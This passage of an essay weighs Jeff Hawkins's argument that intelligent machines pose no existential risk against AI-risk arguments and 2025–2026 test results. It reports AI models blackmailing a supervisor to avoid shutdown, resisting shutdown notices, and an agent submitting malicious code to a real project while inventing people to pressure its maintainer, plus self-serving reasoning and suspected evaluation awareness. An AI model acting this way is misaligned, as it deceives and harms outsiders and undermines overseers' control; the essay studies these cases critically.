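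Limits on access can protect people from a machine with a bad goal if people keep those limits in place as machines become more useful. Byrnes doubts that the machine would need so much control at the start. In his story, an imaginary machine that manages a company copies itself around the internet, earns money, and pays freelancers to receive packages and mix chemicals without knowing that they are making a pandemic virus. The story is speculative, and people could notice at each step, but it describes how a machine could gain power gradually with unwitting human help.

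Hawkins's two conditions are also less independent than his argument suggests, because a machine with a reason to avoid interruption also has a reason to acquire the means to prevent it. The chance that both hold may therefore not be negligible, even if each is unlikely. As an illustration, if each had a probability of one in ten and they were unrelated, both would hold one time in a hundred. But if half of the machines that ignored later orders went on to acquire the means to prevent interruption, both would hold one time in twenty.

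Hawkins also expects engineers to build in safety features. He gives the example of his car, which follows his commands until it detects an obstacle and then brakes by itself. This is an odd example for his purposes, because the car is safe because it sometimes overrides its driver. So he doesn't want a machine that accepts every new order either. Engineers have to decide which orders a machine should refuse and make sure it refuses only those.

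Unlike a car, which doesn't try to get round its brakes, a machine that wanted to copy itself might try to get round a ban on copying. Byrnes imagines a module that blocks any attempt to duplicate the machine's source code. It would be useful while the machine was immature, but a machine much more intelligent than the module would probably find a way past it. Engineers could make the machine want to keep the module, and it might then even repair the module when it broke, but they would again have to install the right motivation. Or they could build a barrier that no intelligence can defeat. Byrnes thinks a proposal by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter and colleagues might work, but its nested airtight boxes, Faraday cages and laser interlocks are far more elaborate than an automatic brake.

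### The exchange with Harris

Harris put a different objection to Hawkins on his podcast on 9 July 2021. According to the blog post *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, he argued that machines will think many times faster than people, so fast that their makers won't understand what is going on inside them. He said that with so much complexity, there must be countless ways to end up in grave danger despite good intentions. Hawkins granted that there was risk but denied that it was existential. He said people who fear an existential threat "don't understand what intelligence is" and confuse it with how humans have treated animals and one another. He expected something more like a smart computer, "unless we put some bad things in it".

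Hawkins added that people could make bad cars too, but don't. The blogger replied that societies tend to say this about their norms until the norms collapse. The blogger's worry was about bad intentions, whereas Harris's objection concerned makers with good intentions who cannot follow what their machine is doing. Hawkins's answer assumes that these makers would know if they had put something bad in it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the term "alignment survival story" for a future in which AI becomes extremely powerful and humanity survives because people align it with human values. Hawkins relies on a version of this story in which alignment is easy. One challenge the philosophers raise to the story is that AIs will form goals that conflict with ours.

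Hawkins returned to the exchange soon afterwards on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Harris had used the word "intuition", and Hawkins said he had immediately thought, "that's the cause of the problem". He felt that he was describing a mechanism he understood, while most people who worried were filling a gap in their knowledge by imagining something like a human or an animal. He argued that an artificial neocortex can't decide to acquire ambitions, just as a computer can't decide to add a register (an internal storage unit) to itself, whatever software it runs.

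Fridman objected that the engineers of Twitter's recommendation algorithm had understood how it worked but not what it would do to society once millions of people used it. Hawkins agreed that AI was a dangerous technology and that nobody could foresee all its uses, but he insisted that some things, including machines with their own purposes, are impossible unless people go out of their way to create them. However, registers are part of a machine's fixed hardware, while the machine works out its plans from what it has learned, so knowing how the planner works doesn't reveal every plan it will find.

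Fridman came close to Omohundro's argument when he suggested that a sense of mortality might help a machine accomplish its goals. Hawkins replied that an artificial neocortex would never conclude, "I understand the world, therefore I care to live." Fridman had asked about a machine with a goal, and Hawkins's reply is fair only for a machine without one. Hawkins acknowledged in the same conversation that a complete system would need ideas about dangers and things it shouldn't do. He called building those in "a very interesting problem", which is more cautious than his book's comparison with automatic brakes.

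By the end he had returned to self-replication as the danger, and he urged people never to create a system capable of it. He meant physical replication, in which a factory would have to mine its own materials, find its own energy and build more factories without human help. He thought nobody would manage that in the next hundred years. Confident predictions like this have failed before. According to MIT Technology Review, the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Even if he was right about factories, a program can copy itself onto computers that people have already built, as Byrnes's company manager does. A ban on self-replicating machines would have to prevent that too.

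## The disputed points and the AI systems of 2025 and 2026

The coffee robot is imaginary, but since 2025 researchers have put real AI systems into similar situations. Most of these systems are large language models, neural networks that developers train first to predict human-written text and then, by reward, to give useful answers and complete tasks. People call such a model an agent when it has access to a computer and can work through a long task by itself. What agents have done bears on three factual questions on which Hawkins and the risk proponents disagree: whether machines can develop harmful aims that nobody designed into them, whether machines can speed up their own improvement, and whether a theory of the neocortex applies to the machines companies have built.

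### Blackmail and shutdown tests

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes a test published in 2025 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Claude 4 had access to fictional emails from which it could work out that a supervisor intended to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

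In "Agentic Misalignment", a longer study of such behaviour, Anthropic's researchers tried to remove the obvious motive by giving the models no explicit goal and telling them that the system replacing them would have the same goals. Most of the models still resorted to blackmail. Some wrote in their reasoning that self-preservation was critical, and others expressed doubt about the description of the replacement. The researchers thought the behaviour probably came from a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the set-up, but they could not tell how much each contributed.

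This version of the test is awkward for Hawkins, because no engineer had given the models a wish to survive. It is also very artificial. Its story includes a threat and a guilty secret, which practically suggest blackmail. Human writing contains plenty of blackmailers and quite a few fictional computers that refuse to be switched off, so a model might produce a blackmail threat just by continuing the scene in a likely way, without wanting anything.

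That objection weakens the evidence for a survival drive, but it also shows a gap in Zador and LeCun's argument from evolution. Machines did not evolve by natural selection, but the people who wrote the training text did, and a model can learn from that text how someone with evolved motives behaves. Neither their argument nor Hawkins's accounts for this possibility.

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test in 2025. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to solve a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model received a notice that its next request for a problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

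An instruction to allow the shutdown cut resistance to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. When the researchers told Grok 4 to comply even if that interrupted its task, it still resisted 67 per cent of the time. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when they told it that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that models resisted shutdown for a more ordinary reason than a wish to survive. They read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote during Palisade's test and concluded that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. The model often treated the shutdown notice as part of the puzzle. Once they made clear that compliance came first, the resistance vanished, both in Gemini and in two OpenAI models. Thorstad reports that it also vanished when they explained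 that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which should have increased the resistance if the models wanted to survive.

The DeepMind researchers' finding supports Hawkins's claim that capable machines do not automatically acquire a survival instinct. It gives much less support to his conclusion, because Omohundro and Bostrom never assumed such an instinct. They predicted that a machine would resist shutdown when shutdown would interfere with its goal, which is roughly what the DeepMind researchers found. Palisade's team had not claimed that the models had a survival drive either. One of its members later wrote that Nanda agreed with the team that much of the resistance came from something like a drive to complete the task.

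Clear instructions mostly worked, so Hawkins could reply that engineers only have to give them. But the instructions that worked named the exact behaviour to avoid, and engineers can't list every harmful shortcut in advance.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests new models, encountered several shortcuts it had not thought to forbid. It was measuring how well agents could attack a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. Its *Incident Report* (August 2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with one model, Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the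 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but its instructions also didn't forbid it, because until then it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. A faulty prompt sometimes made the task look impossible by legitimate means, but in some runs the agent behaved this way even when it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

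A defender of Hawkins could fairly say that the developers gave Mythos 5 a motivation when they trained it to complete tasks, but it is the kind of motivation he recommends, one that suits the machine's job. Anthropic did not set out to produce the "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" that its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) names as one of two faults in the models' alignment revealed by the summer's incidents.

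The other fault was motivated reasoning. During the attack, Mythos 5 had written that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the exercise. In UK AISI's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. They recreated the moment before it in a simulation, added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue. With about four of these, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would do harm. With all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. When they then added an explicit order not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

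Hawkins and Bostrom both separate what a system knows from what it pursues, and this result fits that view. It fits less well with Hawkins's story of the tigers, in which the neocortex reports the two routes to food and has no preference between them, because here the goal may have distorted the models' judgment of the facts. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of plainly invalid argument that models gave about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which would permit the attack. Mythos 5, for instance, often inferred that a maintainer who used AI coding tools must be an AI. The researchers think the bias came from a push to finish the task, though they call their evidence for the cause relatively indirect.

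The same team then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether Mythos 5 was a special case. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason given in its written reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | practical obstacles |
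| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | harmful or out of bounds |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | practical obstacles |

The low figures for Anthropic's later models are encouraging for anyone who, like Hawkins, trusts engineers to correct their mistakes. But those models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, and may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. GPT-6 Astra's 32 per cent is also hard to interpret, because in 89 per cent of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and it might act differently on the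 real internet.

The off switch that Hawkins relied on in 2015 worked when UK AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert. By then the activity had gone on for up to three days, because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. None of the four behaviours it considered most significant involved a model copying itself, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment. But one agent left messages, accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them, so some of its work outlasted the run without self-replication.

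### The sceptics' readings of the incidents

Many headlines called these agents "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) rejects the word as anthropomorphism that obscures more important issues. Hawkins has made the same complaint about AI commentary for twenty years. The complaint is a good reason to avoid the word, but the maintainer would have had to deal with the malicious code whatever anyone called the agent.

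Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979 and now teaches at Stanford, is harsher about the alarm. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he tells Lehmann (2026) that people fear AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and decide to wipe out humanity. He calls this "complete and absolute nonsense". He compares chatbots to a dog that can bark but can't bite, though he considers agents different, and he would rather discuss cybersecurity and product liability. UK AISI's account of Mythos 5 describes nothing like the uprising he dismisses. But his objection is to a Skynet scenario, and Bostrom's argument requires only an agent that treats people as obstacles or tools.

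Some figures also support the sceptics. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as serious. That is a very low rate, although most of those transcripts gave a model little opportunity to do the same. Only 9.2 million contained enough signs of internet access to be reviewed again, and Claude itself did that review. It did find all four known cases again, but Järviniemi and colleagues warn that a model's false justifications can mislead the person or model checking its work.

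Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown and that some future ones probably will. He disputes the inference that machines will resist even when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe. Palisade's test involved no significant harm to anyone. A machine may also have several goals, and if one of them is to respect people's wishes, a catastrophe would defeat that goal. Thorstad published this in June 2026, a month before the UK AISI incident. That incident did involve real targets, but it was nowhere near a catastrophe, and a wide gap remains between it and the kind of resistance Thorstad doubts.

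### Machines doing AI research

In 2015 nobody could measure how much machines contributed to their own improvement. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, now tracks something close to it: the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025) that this length, measured mostly on software tasks, had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour.

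AI models already help study other models. Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5 to run the tests in their 100 scenarios. Claude read 9.2 million transcripts for Anthropic, which would take one person more than 75 working years at a minute each. Both jobs involved checking existing models, so they are only indirect evidence about machines that design better ones.

Even when agents can do a large share of the tasks in a project, the work left to people limits how much faster it goes. If agents did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would go twice as fast. If agents did 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration therefore comes when people have little left to do, and the tasks that agents do badly matter more than the agents' average score.

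In Bostrom's formula, all of this concerns the effort that goes into improvement. The forecast also depends on how quickly further improvements get harder, which none of this shows. The wall of complexity that Bengio suspected could still lie ahead, so faster research doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion is coming.

### Whether the theory covers language models

None of these systems copies the neocortex. They have no cortical columns and no reference frames of the kind Hawkins describes, and their developers train them by reward. Hawkins can therefore say that his theory was never about them, and his comments on chatbots suggest that he would. In a 2023 interview with Sima, *AI will not destroy humanity*, he said that "chatbots only know the statistics of text". He said that people learn by moving about, touching things and seeing what happens, and that without this ChatGPT would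 "forever be limited in what it can do". He mentioned misinformation and warfare as risks of AI but saw no direct existential risk.

Hawkins still thinks real machine intelligence has to be based on the brain. In *AI Isn't Intelligent*, an episode of the podcast Life with Machines, he treats deep learning as pattern matching and expects brain-like machines to surpass human intelligence eventually. That is hard to reconcile with the claim in his 2021 book that superhuman intelligence is impossible. Daniel Faggella also interviewed him for "Worthy Successor", a series on The Trajectory about what kinds of intelligence deserve to steer the future after humanity. The episode, *Building a Knowledge-Preserving AGI to Live Beyond Us*, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Its title describes a machine that keeps knowledge and outlasts people,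 which is much stranger than the smart computer he had described to Harris.

If language models are not intelligent in Hawkins's sense, Mythos 5 is not a counterexample to his theory, which is about machines with an artificial cortex. But the essay said in general terms that intelligent machines would not turn on people, and most readers would have taken that to cover whatever the AI industry went on to build. The industry built language models, and if Hawkins's theory does not cover them, it can't reassure readers about them.

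The exclusion also implies that a machine can do damage without being intelligent as Hawkins defines it. He tied the danger to drives that a cortex lacks. Mythos 5 had no old brain and, by his definition, little understanding, yet it planned over many steps and tried to manipulate a stranger. His remark that a chatbot can't interact with the world is also out of date. Even without bodies, agents write and run programs, send messages to people, and can observe the results.

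Hawkins might still hope that brain-based machines will replace language models and prove safer. He accepts that such machines would need some substitute for the old brain before they did anything useful, and if Byrnes is right, they would also need reward to think well. Their designers would then have to make sure that a machine given a sensible job did not do it in ways they had never considered, the problem Anthropic had with Mythos 5.
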